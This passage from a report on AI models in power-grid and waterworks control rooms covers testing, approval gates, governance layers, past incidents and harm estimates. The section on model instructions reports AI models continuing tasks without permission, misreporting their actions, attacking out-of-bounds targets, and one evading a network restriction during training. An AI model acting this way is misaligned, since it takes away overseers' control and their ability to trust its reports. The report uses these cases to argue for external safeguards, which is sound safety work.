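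Even a demonstration without mistakes would leave most of the uncertainty in place. If an assistant handles n independent scenarios without an error, the highest true error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The value of p is 95% for one scenario, 45% for five and 26% for ten. The utility would need about 300 flawless scenarios to bring p down to 1%. The formula also assumes that the scenarios resemble what operators will face, but people who give demonstrations usually choose cases that the tool can handle.

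Real emergencies are too rare to supply 300 tests, so a utility would have to create most of the tests in its training simulator. It could also run the assistant in the background during normal shifts, with its advice hidden from the operators, and compare that advice with what they did. Such a trial is safe, but it mostly covers uneventful shifts.

| What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
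|---|---|
| The operator can open the full alarm list behind any summary | In simulator exercises, testers leave one critical alarm out of the summary and record whether operators find it in time |
| Each recommendation shows the measurements it relies on and their age | Testers freeze a sensor reading, and the assistant marks the value as old or withholds its advice |
| People who did not build the assistant score its advice | A written report gives the number of scenarios, how the scorers chose them and every error |
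| The assistant cannot send commands to equipment | Testers sign in with the assistant's own account, try to send commands and fail |
| Operators can manage without the assistant | Each shift completes regular drills with it switched off |

The drills also address the risk, raised by CISA and ASD's ACSC, that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

### Advice at a waterworks

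Under this view, an assistant at a waterworks could recommend chemical doses, a use of AI in water treatment that Chandrasekeran suggests. For example, when heavy rain turns river water cloudy, the assistant could read the cloudiness, temperature and flow, find similar days in the records and recommend more of the chemical that makes particles clump together.

The operator can check this advice with a jar test, in which staff stir samples of the raw water with different doses and see which one clears best. The test does the same job as eGridGPT's simulation but uses real water instead of a model, and a works with full storage tanks usually has time for it. A water utility could therefore require a jar test before anyone follows a recommendation to change the dose by more than a set amount, and could use the test records to check whether staff comply.

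Advice about disinfectant needs more caution. Too little chlorine can leave microbes alive in water that looks clear, and the harm may go unnoticed until customers fall ill. A utility could let the assistant report falling chlorine levels but have the operator set the dose by the existing approved method.

Small plants that run unattended at night are a harder case, because a technician with only a phone has little way to check the assistant's advice. The utility should at least send the measurements with the advice and specify the conditions under which the technician must go to the site before changing anything.

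### From advice to a yes-or-no prompt

A small change in screen design can turn advice into a request for approval. Kroposki presents SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, with a sample conversation in which an operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. SEA-IT reports that measurements from many substations have stopped and asks whether to restart the communication link, yes or no. It finds overloaded lines and offers to repeat the power-flow calculation, again yes or no. Then it reports falling frequency and asks whether to redispatch the generators (change how much power they produce).

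The operator answers all three prompts in the same way, but the consequences differ greatly. Repeating a calculation takes a few seconds of computer time, while redispatching generators changes the physical grid. SEA-IT is giving advice if "yes" only records the operator's agreement and the operator then makes the change through the normal controls. But if "yes" sends the change to the generators, the assistant has prepared an action that the operator only approves.

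The laboratory's plans suggest that such tools will move towards preparing actions. Kroposki lists automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of future control rooms. A utility that wants only advice should therefore ask the vendor what happens each time an operator answers "yes" to a prompt, and confirm this on a test system. If a "yes" can affect equipment, safety depends on both the operator's judgement and the software between the prompt and the equipment.

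## The view that assistants may prepare actions if software enforces the operator's approval

People who would let assistants prepare actions want utilities to start by building an approval gate that the model cannot bypass. They argue that once the gate blocks every command that an authorised person has not approved, the assistant can do more useful work than writing text.

Suppose a crew needs a line out of service for repairs. An assistant that only advises can suggest the order in which to open the breakers, but the operator must then enter each operation by hand. One that prepares actions could load the whole sequence, simulate the grid after each step and show the results beside the draft. That saves time and avoids typing errors, but the operator also loses the chance to notice a wrong step while entering it by hand.

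### Why instructions to the model are not enough

A utility can make unauthorised actions less likely by giving the model a standing instruction never to act without permission, but this does not rule them out, because an LLM generates each reply from probabilities.

A recent decision by OpenAI shows that this is a practical problem. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The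 UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated cyber tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had placed out of bounds.

None of these tests involved a utility, and OpenAI found the problem before release. But a utility has far fewer means of testing a model than OpenAI, and a vendor's update may replace the model the utility tested. A limit in separate software stays the same when the model changes. Better models may still need that limit. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making a model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour.

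The inaccurate reports matter as well. If a model can misstate what it did, the utility needs a record that other software writes.

Limits outside the model can also fail. On 20 September, according to Mint, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A utility should therefore have testers try to bypass the approval gate before it accepts a vendor's claim that the model cannot bypass it.

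### Listed tools for a transmission control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) describes a design that builds such limits into software. The assistant answers questions about the Greek transmission network using a digital twin with 46 lines and a store of past measurements.

The LLM has no direct access to the data or the simulator. It can produce only a request to run one tool with particular settings, or a final answer. Separate software, which Mylonas and colleagues call the governance layer, inspects that output and enforces four rules:

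1. Only listed tools run. The nine tools find and retrieve measurements, read notifications, look up the network's layout, simulate it and start forecasts. The layer also rejects badly formed settings, such as an impossible date, before they reach a tool.
2. Each run has a step limit, which is five by default. A model that has used up its steps must answer with what it has.
3. A tool with side effects waits until the operator approves it.
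4. Every number in an answer comes from a tool's result or from the settings of the request, never from the model.

When the model requests a tool that requires approval, the layer suspends the request, shows it to the operator and creates a token tied to that operator, session, tool and settings. An approval to simulate the loss of one line therefore does not cover any other line. The token works once and expires after five minutes by default. The operator approves on a separate prompt, so nothing typed in the chat counts as approval.

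The fourth rule deals with invented numbers. The layer gives the model each result under a label, such as F1 for a maximum load, and the model writes the label where the number should go. The layer then fills in the value with its unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the tool's results instead. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends the same principle for power systems in general, with a check against physical limits before any value reaches the operator. However, the model still writes the words around the numbers, so an answer could give a line's correct load and wrongly call the line safe.

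The tools that required approval in this study were one that simulates a line outage and two that start forecasts. None could operate a breaker. The study therefore tests whether the software blocks these tools until the operator approves, but an operator who approved the wrong request would only have run the wrong simulation or forecast, without causing a power cut.

### What happened with and without the gate

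Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, ranging from simple data requests to missing data, failed services and deliberate attacks. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small open model, making 590 runs. The model chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the 310 runs that called for an ordinary answer, and the whole task succeeded in 93.7% of all 590 runs. The four rules held in every run, and the layer blocked all 15 of the model's requests for unlisted tools.

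The team then ran the tasks three times on each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the models. The rules again held in every run, but passing a fixed set of tests does not prove that the failure rate is zero.

The rules cannot stop the model from choosing the wrong tool or settings, which caused the remaining errors in 11 of the 310 ordinary runs. For example, the model retrieved a generation forecast when the question was about load, or simulated the hour next to the one requested. Each answer contained a real, correctly labelled number that did not answer the question. An operator could catch this by reading the label.

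When the team removed the layer, the same model ran all 45 requests that should have waited for approval, which confirms that the gate, not the model, had been holding them back. The tools' results now supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the answers, and the model made up values in all 30 runs where data was missing.

The 39.2% figure reflects the loss of several protections at once. When the team switched off only the two that handle numbers, 93.2% of answers on the tasks that depend on those two protections still had supported numbers. A utility that copies only part of the design should therefore test that part rather than rely on the results for the whole design.

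The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the model took about 1.9 seconds with a single user, so the delay from the checks is not a reason to reject a gate. Reading a request properly takes an operator longer than the checks do, but the study did not measure that time.

The team also tested the layer with the LLM replaced by fixed rules that match words in a request to a tool. This simpler version completed 77.4% of the ordinary tasks, against 92.5% with the LLM. However, 36 of its 42 failures were on tasks that need two tools in turn, which its design does not support. On the other ordinary tasks, it succeeded in 144 of 150 runs (96%). The team generated its questions from templates, which probably suit fixed rules better than operators' own wording would. Even so, a utility whose staff mostly ask simple questions should try the simpler software first.

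### Line openings in a fixed grammar

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (February 2026) used a model to propose actions that would change the grid itself. In dangerous fire weather, some utilities switch off lines that could start a wildfire, and the remaining lines may then overload. Opening one more line can help, because electricity divides among all the available routes and removing one changes the flow on the others. But an optimisation program can take a long time to find the best lines to open.

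Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, by training it further on examples of the task. It first learned to imitate the optimisation program's answers, and then to prefer plans that kept voltages closer to normal. The model must write its plans in a fixed grammar. "open(S6:135)" means that the operator should open line 135 in corridor S6, and "do_nothing" means that no further line should be opened. The grammar cannot express any other kind of action, such as closing a line.

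Software checks that each plan follows the grammar, names only lines that are available and opens no more than three. It then runs a power-flow calculation. The system can also generate several plans, discard those that fail and keep the best. If none passes, it falls back on a default such as doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe only if the grid is already safe, which it may not be during a shutoff, so the software should also alert the operator.

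The tests used the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid with 186 lines, and 200 shutoff scenarios divided between training and testing. Without fine-tuning, the model's plans failed a full power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios, meaning the software could not find a workable state for the grid. Fine-tuning reduced the failures to less than 10%.

A small conventional neural network, trained on the same examples, failed least often, but it produced more very expensive plans. The fine-tuned LLM had better typical voltages in the scenarios where both worked. These results are good evidence for checking every plan, since the fine-tuned LLM still failed sometimes, but weaker evidence for using an LLM to choose the lines.

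No operator took part in this study either. Mylonas and colleagues tested an approval gate only on actions that could not affect the grid. Chehade and Zhu tested plans that could affect it, but had no one to approve them. A utility that wants an LLM to draft breaker operations for approval would have to test that combination itself.

### What a simulation leaves out

Simulating a command before its release catches many mistakes that a format check misses. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured how well this works when the simulator's data is wrong. The software applies this rule:

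release = [the command is well formed] × [the predicted grid state is within limits]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a command must pass both checks. If it fails either one, the software does nothing to the grid and sends the operator a list of the limits the command would break.

Rafy used a small test grid with 14 connection points. In 500 trials, a random generator stood in for an LLM under attack and proposed 421 unsafe commands. A format check alone released all 421 because they were all well formed, while the full check released none. That result proves little about safety, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same calculation was used to define unsafe commands and to detect them.

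The more useful results come from trials in which the simulator and the grid differed:

| Size of the error in the simulator's data | Unsafe commands accepted when load readings are wrong by up to this much | Unsafe commands accepted when real line limits are lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong line limits do more harm because they all err in the same direction, while errors in load readings partly cancel out. Suppose the simulator lists a line's limit as 100 megawatts, but on a hot, still day the line can safely carry only 80. A command that raises its load to 90 passes the check and overloads the line. The percentages come from a tiny grid with invented limits and would differ elsewhere. A utility can lower its own percentage by adding a safety margin, but the check will then block more safe commands.

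Even with better data, Rafy's simulator would not calculate voltages or cover failures that spread from one line to the next. It checks one command at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a series of commands. It also omits the first seconds after a breaker opens, when a grid can become unstable even if the state it would settle into is acceptable.

Other software can simulate those seconds. *AgentiGrid* (2026) describes an LLM agent that runs such simulations. The agent issued the correct commands in all 120 test sessions, but the task was simple and the agent is an early proof of concept.

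To protect crews, the gate should also check the electronic tags that operators place on equipment in the supervisory system to block its use.

If an approval stays valid for five minutes, as in the Greek design, the grid may change before the command goes out. For real control actions, the software should repeat the simulation with fresh measurements immediately before releasing the command.

### When the operator approves the wrong action

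An approval gate stops unapproved actions, but it does not stop a wrong action that the operator approves. In Mylonas and colleagues' main test, 3 of 60 approval requests named only one of the two lines in the task. The gate held each request for a decision, as designed. But a test script gave all the approvals, so the study cannot show whether a person would have noticed the missing line. The team plans a control-room simulation to test whether operators catch errors such as data from the wrong source.

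On a real grid, this kind of error could put a crew in danger. Suppose a work order names line 41, but the assistant drafts the commands for line 14. The grid can run without line 14, so the simulation shows no problem. The operator, who has approved dozens of correct drafts that week, approves this one too. The crew arrives at line 41, which is still live. They should discover this when they test the line before touching it, but neither the gate nor the simulation stopped the error.

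The utility could restore part of the check that manual entry provided by having the operator type the equipment number from the original work order before approving. The software would then compare it with the number in the draft. This takes a few seconds and catches a mismatch even if the operator has only glanced at the draft. It does not help if the work order is wrong.

The right person also has to give the approval. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists role-based access control, traceability and human oversight among the requirements for AI agents that run studies for transmission operators. A vendor's promise of a "human in the loop" is too vague to meet these requirements. For example, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for experts who correct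 an LLM's scores while a grid controller is being trained. Nobody approves the controller's individual actions afterwards.

| What the utility should require | What would show that it is met |
|---|---|
| The assistant can reach equipment only through the gate | Testers who control the assistant's account try to send commands by every other route and fail |
| Each approval covers one command with exact settings | Testers alter a command after approval, reuse an old approval and try an expired one, and the gate blocks all of them |
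| The software repeats the physical check just before release | Testers change the simulated grid after approval so that the command becomes unsafe, and the software blocks it |
| The physical check allows for wrong data | A test report gives the share of unsafe commands accepted when line limits and load readings are wrong by stated amounts |
| Operators compare each draft with the original request | In simulator exercises, testers plant wrong equipment numbers and count how many drafts operators approve |
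| The gate, not the model, writes the log | Auditors match the gate's log with the control system's own record of commands |

### Prepared actions at a waterworks

All of these tests used power grids. At a waterworks, an assistant might prepare the overnight pump schedule for the operator to approve before the end of the shift. A hydraulic model, which calculates pressures, flows and tank levels, would replace the power-flow calculation.

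Checking a pump schedule against a hydraulic model would have similar weaknesses. If the model assumes that a pump delivers its rated flow but wear has reduced that flow, a schedule that passes the check could leave a tank too low by morning. A model that covers only pressures, flows and levels would also miss water that stands in a tank so long that its chlorine fades.

Because water systems change slowly, the software could release the schedule one hour at a time and compare the tank level with the prediction after each hour. If the two differed by more than a set amount, it would return to the normal schedule and call the operator.

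Chemical doses need a stricter limit, because an operator could approve a draft with a misplaced decimal point. The local controller should reject any dose outside a fixed range, regardless of who approved it, and the assistant should not be able to change that range.

For plants that run unattended at night, the utility could allow remote approval only for actions that are easy to reverse, such as starting a standby pump, and require someone on site for the rest.

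## What a wrong summary or wrong advice can cause

How strict these limits need to be depends on what an error would cause if they failed to stop it. The effect varies with the state of the equipment and the remaining safeguards, so the same mistake can result in a ten-minute delay or a citywide blackout.

The events below show what happens when utility staff act on wrong or missing information, and which safeguards work. None of them involved AI, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an assistant would make mistakes.

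### A switching step left out

On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped two steps of a switching order. The blackout that followed spread in 11 minutes and cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, investigated it jointly with NERC (FERC and NERC, 2012).

The technician had come to isolate a capacitor bank, equipment that lets a long line carry more power. He had switched such banks about a dozen times. The control-room operator read steps 6 to 16 of the written order to him, and he repeated each one. He completed step 6 but, distracted by arranging help for a later step, wrote the time beside step 8. When he looked at the sheet again, he continued from step 9, skipping steps 7 and 8. Step 8 would have closed a switch to let the current bypass the bank. Because that switch was still open, the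 next switch began to arc when he opened it. The arc grew until it joined two of the line's conductors, and the protection system disconnected the line in 43 milliseconds.

In this case the written order was correct. If an assistant had drafted an order without step 8, the technician would have opened the same switch. Reading the steps back would not have caught the omission, because it only confirms that two people are working from the same text.

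The technician was the first person in danger, since he stood under the arcing 500-kilovolt line and kept cranking the switch to break the arc. The utilities restored San Diego's power in 12 hours, but a fatal burn would have been irreversible. The protection relays worked correctly, but they act only after a fault has begun. An interlock that prevents the second switch from opening until the first has closed would stop this error regardless of who wrote the order.

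### A wrong operating limit

The grid should have survived losing that line. NERC's standards require operators to run the grid so that it stays stable after any single failure, and the line had tripped two months earlier without a cascade. On 8 September the line was carrying about 78% of its limit, but FERC and NERC found that the limit was invalid that day because nobody had properly studied how protection systems would respond to a failure.

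When the line tripped, its power moved to other routes and immediately overloaded two transformers in California. Their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds. The transformers' owner knew that losing both would overload a third, but its plan relied on turbines that take about ten minutes to start, and the third transformer disconnected after four. It would have disconnected even sooner if its relay had been set at the intended 120% of the normal rating instead of 207%. The investigators calculated that shifting 600 megawatts of generation from Arizona to California beforehand would have kept the first two transformers below their trip setting.

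An assistant could cause a similar failure by quoting a limit without its condition. The other main route into San Diego had a limit of 2,200 megawatts, which rose to 2,500 when part of the Arizona line was out of service. An answer that gave only the 2,500 figure would let operators load the route 300 megawatts too heavily on a normal day.

If exceeding a limit could start a cascade, operators have 15 minutes to get back within it, cutting off customers if necessary, according to Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*. If the displayed limit is too high, nobody sees the violation or starts to respond. The error can cause no harm for months, then affect millions of people within minutes when a line fails. Relays still protect each piece of equipment because they respond to the actual current, but each one that trips pushes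 more power onto neighbouring equipment. The assistant should therefore show limits taken directly from the control system, with the conditions under which they apply, and testers should change a limit in that system and check that the assistant shows the new value.

### A missed alarm

Missed alarms contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, the largest in North American history. It affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

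At about 14:14, the alarm program stalled at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. The blackout began shortly after 16:00, so the operators had almost two hours to respond.

They also had other sources of information. Neighbouring grid operators and a nuclear plant telephoned about lines that seemed to have tripped. A FirstEnergy operator dismissed one report because it did not match his screens. Automatic messages alerted the company's IT staff that servers had failed, and at 15:08 they restarted one. Its programs appeared to be running, but the IT staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were working, and they first heard about the problem at 15:42.

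An alarm summary that omits the important alarm could mislead an operator in the same way, and the operator might also distrust a caller who contradicts it. Phone calls, direct measurements and relays would remain as safeguards, though relays cannot show the operator why the grid is weakening.

The alarm program moved to the backup server still stalled and brought that server down 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts kept scrolling but drew flat lines from the last valid readings. A utility could guard against silent failure by sending a harmless test alarm through the system every few minutes and alerting the operator by a separate route if the alarm does not appear in the assistant's summary.

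### A wrong chemical dose

On 6 July 1988, a relief tanker driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate to an unattended treatment works near Camelford, in south-west England. Treatment works use this chemical to clump particles together before filtering, but the driver emptied his load into a tank after the filters. *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023) reports that the driver did not know the site, the tanks had no labels, and one key opened every lock.

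The Committee on Toxicity's *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013) gives the timeline. The delivery began at 17:03, and customers started complaining about the taste at around 20:00. Staff blamed the acidic water on the equipment that adds lime, a reasonable guess since Marsh describes the lime pump as unreliable. At about 23:00 they began flushing the mains. This drew much of the chemical out of the works into the pipes and killed fish in two rivers. They discovered the real cause on the morning of 8 July, when somebody noticed the proper storage tank was low.

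An assistant could have directed the driver to the wrong tank. If staff had asked why the water was acidic, an assistant that searches past records would probably have found the lime pump's earlier faults and suggested the same wrong cause. Links to genuine documents would have made this advice look well supported.

The works supplied about 7,000 properties. High concentrations lasted about a week, but cleaning the network took one to two years. The acidic water also dissolved copper and lead from pipes. The Committee on Toxicity judged lasting harm from the aluminium unlikely, but recommended further study of people who had been infants or unborn at the time. A coroner said in 2012 that the incident may have contributed to one woman's death, according to the BBC's *Camelford water poisoning*.

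Labels, a different key for each tank and a monitor on the water leaving the works could have helped at Camelford. A dose limit in the controller would not have helped, because the delivery bypassed the dosing equipment.

A dose limit helps when someone enters a wrong setting. In February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and quickly changed it back. The county sheriff blamed a remote intruder, but the former city manager said in 2023 that an employee had probably made a mistake. A controller with a fixed upper limit would have rejected the setting in either case.

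### An unnoticed loss of disinfection

People at Camelford could taste that something was wrong, but a loss of disinfection may give no such warning.

In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well at Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800 people. The bacteria overwhelmed the chlorine. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Some of the children who survived may have lasting kidney damage. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, traced what happened day by day:

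| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| On or shortly after 12 May | Contaminated water reaches residents |
| 13 to 15 May | Staff visit the well daily but do not measure the chlorine |
| 15 May | Staff take water samples |
| 17 May | The laboratory reports contamination to the utility's general manager |
| 19 May | Health officials ask about the water, and the manager conceals the results |
| 21 May | Health officials tell residents to boil their water |

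Laboratory samples are an important barrier, but the tests take at least 24 hours and people drink the water in the meantime. O'Connor estimated that a warning on 19 May would have avoided 300 to 400 illnesses, so most of the victims would have fallen ill anyway. He concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak by raising an alarm and probably shutting off the well.

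The other barriers failed together because the same few people were responsible for all of them. They added too little chlorine, mislabelled sample bottles and, for more than 20 years, made up the chlorine readings on most days. An assistant that accurately summarised the daily logs would still have reported normal chlorine levels when the water had too little.

Even with honest records, a summary can easily omit that nobody took a reading. A water utility should require the assistant to list every missing reading and to take chlorine values from the instrument, not from typed entries. Testers can delete a reading and check that the summary lists it as missing. An automatic shut-off should get its signal directly from the monitor, not through the assistant.

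### A valve left in the wrong position

Valve errors can take much longer to cause harm. Suppose a summary of the pump isolation procedure omits the last step, reopening the valves after the repair. The mechanic leaves, and the pump appears ready for use, but its outlet is closed.

Nothing happens until the other pump stops, perhaps three weeks later. The repaired pump then starts, moves no water and overheats while the storage tank drains. Staff may have hours to find the closed valve if the tank is full, but much less time if it is low and the morning peak is starting. Opening the valve restores the flow quickly, but if pressure in the mains has fallen too far, dirty groundwater may already have entered through leaks. Staff would then have to flush and test the mains, and residents might have to boil their water.

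A bypass valve left open around a filter could be more dangerous, because flow and pressure would look normal while poorly treated water reached customers.

Several barriers do not depend on the summary. A flow switch can stop a pump that is moving no water, a level alarm can warn that a tank is draining, and a cloudiness monitor can detect water that has bypassed the filter. The utility should also require a second person to check every valve against the controlled procedure before the pump returns to service, and should run the pump briefly while someone confirms its flow. Catching the error early matters because, after a three-week delay, nobody may connect the damaged pump with the summary, and the assistant's error would never appear in the records.

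### Estimating the number of harmful events

A utility can combine these stages into a rough estimate:

harmful events a year = uses × material-error rate × share not caught × share that passes the remaining barriers

A material error is one that could lead to a wrong action. With invented numbers, suppose that staff use an assistant 10,000 times a year and 1% of its answers contain a material error. Staff fail to catch 30% of those errors, and 1% of the uncaught errors pass every other barrier:

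10,000 × 1% × 30% × 1% = 0.3

That is about one harmful event every three years. If such events occur at random, the utility would have a 41% chance of going three years without one, so a few years without a harmful event are weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

The formula is correct only if the utility measures each share among the cases that reach that stage. It can be badly wrong if the utility measures each factor separately, averages it over all uses and multiplies the averages, because the factors tend to get worse together. An unusual emergency makes the assistant more likely to err, gives the operator less time to check and may already have disabled some barriers. The next example, also invented, has the same averages as the first:

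| | Ordinary conditions | Abnormal conditions | Average over all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 9,000 | 1,000 | |
| Answers with a material error | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Errors not caught | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors that pass the barriers | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Harmful events a year | 0.06 | 2.27 | |

The total is 2.3 harmful events a year, nearly eight times the first estimate, and almost all of them happen in abnormal conditions. A utility should therefore estimate harmful events separately for ordinary and abnormal conditions.

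Barriers can also fail from a shared cause, as the two servers did in 2003 and the staff checks did at Walkerton. If an assistant drafts a switching order from an outdated document, and a second AI tool checks the draft against the same document, both will accept the same mistake. An attacker who altered the document would cause the same failure deliberately.

People make mistakes too, so the utility should make the same estimate for work without the assistant and compare the number of harmful events in the two cases. For example, software that tracked completed steps might have prevented the skipped steps in 2011.

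### Grading uses by consequence

The same formula shows when testing the assistant will not be enough. Suppose a utility will accept only one harmful event in 100 years from a particular use. If the other invented numbers stay the same, the highest acceptable error rate is:

0.01 ÷ (10,000 × 30% × 1%) = 0.033%

That is one material error in 3,000 answers. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 test questions with no errors, which few utilities could manage. A utility could instead keep the 1% error rate and add an independent barrier that stops 29 of every 30 errors. For the most serious uses, it is therefore more practical to obtain evidence about the barriers than evidence of near-perfect answers.

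This gives four grades:

| Grade | What an uncaught error could cause | Examples | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost time | Finding a spare-parts list; summarising meeting records | Regular spot checks against the sources |
| 2 | Limited equipment damage or a short local interruption, with hours to notice and correct the error | Planning routine maintenance; suggesting a pump schedule while tanks are full | An independent test on the utility's own past cases, with every error reported |
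| 3 | Injury, illness or a wide outage, unless an independent barrier stops it in time | Drafting a switching order for equipment with working interlocks; recommending a chemical dose within a fixed range | The grade 2 test, trials in which operators face planted errors, and a physical test of each barrier |
| 4 | Injury, illness or a wide outage, with no independent barrier that acts in time | Confirming that a line is dead; declaring water safe to drink; hiding alarms from an operator | Test results for the assistant are not enough; staff must rely on the controlled procedure and a direct measurement or the full alarm list |

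The grade should reflect the worst conditions in which staff may use the assistant. The Arizona line tripped in July 2011 without a cascade, and a grade based on that event would have been far too low by September. The grade should also rise when a barrier is out of service. For example, if the automatic shut-off for low chlorine fails, advice on disinfection moves from grade 3 to grade 4 until someone repairs the shut-off.

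The utility should keep a list of every permitted use, its grade, the barriers it depends on and the date each barrier was last tested. An auditor can check the list by picking a use and asking staff to trigger one of its barriers.

These grades do not match the three views. A summary that omits the check that the electrical supply is dead can be grade 4, while a prepared command to start a standby pump may be only grade 2. A utility that sets its rules by task type alone could therefore be too lenient with summaries and too strict with some prepared actions.

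## How accurate the assistants are and how to test them

The estimate of harmful events used an invented error rate of 1%. To get a real rate, a utility must test its own assistant on its own documents, because published tests mostly measure other things. The test should check for errors that could lead to a wrong action.

### Eight errors in a procedure summary

An assistant's summary of a procedure can leave out a step, caution, or precondition. It can also change the order of the steps, alter a number or its unit, follow a superseded revision, name equipment in the wrong plant unit, merge two procedures, or include something that is in no document.

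The invented example below has all of these errors, which would be unusual in a single summary. A waterworks has two treatment streams, and each has two pumps, A and B, that add sodium hypochlorite, a liquid source of chlorine. The procedure switches Stream 2 from pump 2A to pump 2B.

| Controlled procedure, revision 7 | AI assistant's summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition: the Stream 2 chlorine analyser is working. | (nothing) | Missing precondition |
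| Caution: starting a pump with its outlet valve closed can burst the hose. | (nothing) | Missing caution |
| 1. Open both valves on pump 2B. | 1. Open both valves on pump 1B. | Wrong plant unit |
| 2. Start pump 2B at 4.0 litres an hour. | 3. Start the standby pump at 4.0 gallons an hour. | Altered unit |
| 3. Confirm that pump 2B is delivering. | (nothing) | Missing step |
| 4. Stop pump 2A. | 2. Stop pump 2A. | Changed order |
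| 5. Close the outlet valve on pump 2A and leave its inlet valve open. | 4. Close both valves on pump 2A. | Merged with the procedure for removing a pump |
| 6. After 15 minutes, measure the chlorine. | 5. After 30 minutes, measure the chlorine. | Superseded revision (revision 6 gave 30 minutes) |
| 7. If the reading is outside 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre, call the supervisor. | 6. If the reading is low, raise the feed rate by 10%. | Invented content |

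The summary contains three errors, although each line looks reasonable. 4.0 US gallons is about 15 litres, nearly four times the intended dose. Stopping pump 2A first leaves Stream 2 without chlorine until another pump starts. The instruction to close both valves on pump 2A comes from a procedure in which staff first flush the pump with water. Without the flush, hypochlorite between the closed valves gives off gas, and the pressure can burst a pipe.

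Retrieval is usually the source of the error when an answer uses a superseded revision, covers the wrong plant unit or merges procedures. The model is more likely to have caused a change in the order of steps or in a unit of measurement. Omissions can come from either.

### Multiple-choice scores and open questions

EPRI has tested LLMs on more than 2,100 questions about the power sector, which 94 experts wrote, according to the American Public Power Association. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then did so again with web search. Finally, they answered the same questions in their own words. A slide deck, EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), gives the median of three runs for four models, with hard questions counting three times as much as easy ones:

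| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

EPRI concludes in *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) that multiple-choice results overstate real-world performance. Grok 4 had the highest multiple-choice score without web search but the lowest score on open questions. Operators ask open questions, so the multiple-choice test would have been a poor way to choose a model. The top models scored between 46% and 71% on the hardest open questions.

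Newer models have since replaced all four and would probably score higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an assistant can summarise a particular utility's procedures, because the scores measure general knowledge of the power sector. EPRI updates *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as new models appear, but the hub still lists pilots of assistants in utilities' daily work as the next phase.

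The type of question matters in nuclear engineering too. Models in *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tended to do better on yes-or-no questions and much worse on complex numerical ones. Part of the difference is luck, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A utility should therefore score numerical questions separately.

### Tests in which the assistant searches documents

An assistant that retrieves documents should do better than a model that answers from memory, but how much better depends on how it searches. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two chapters, totaling 512 pages, of the safety report for a NuScale reactor. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered 200 questions about the text, tables and drawings. Three LLMs marked the answers and accepted 81.5% by majority vote.

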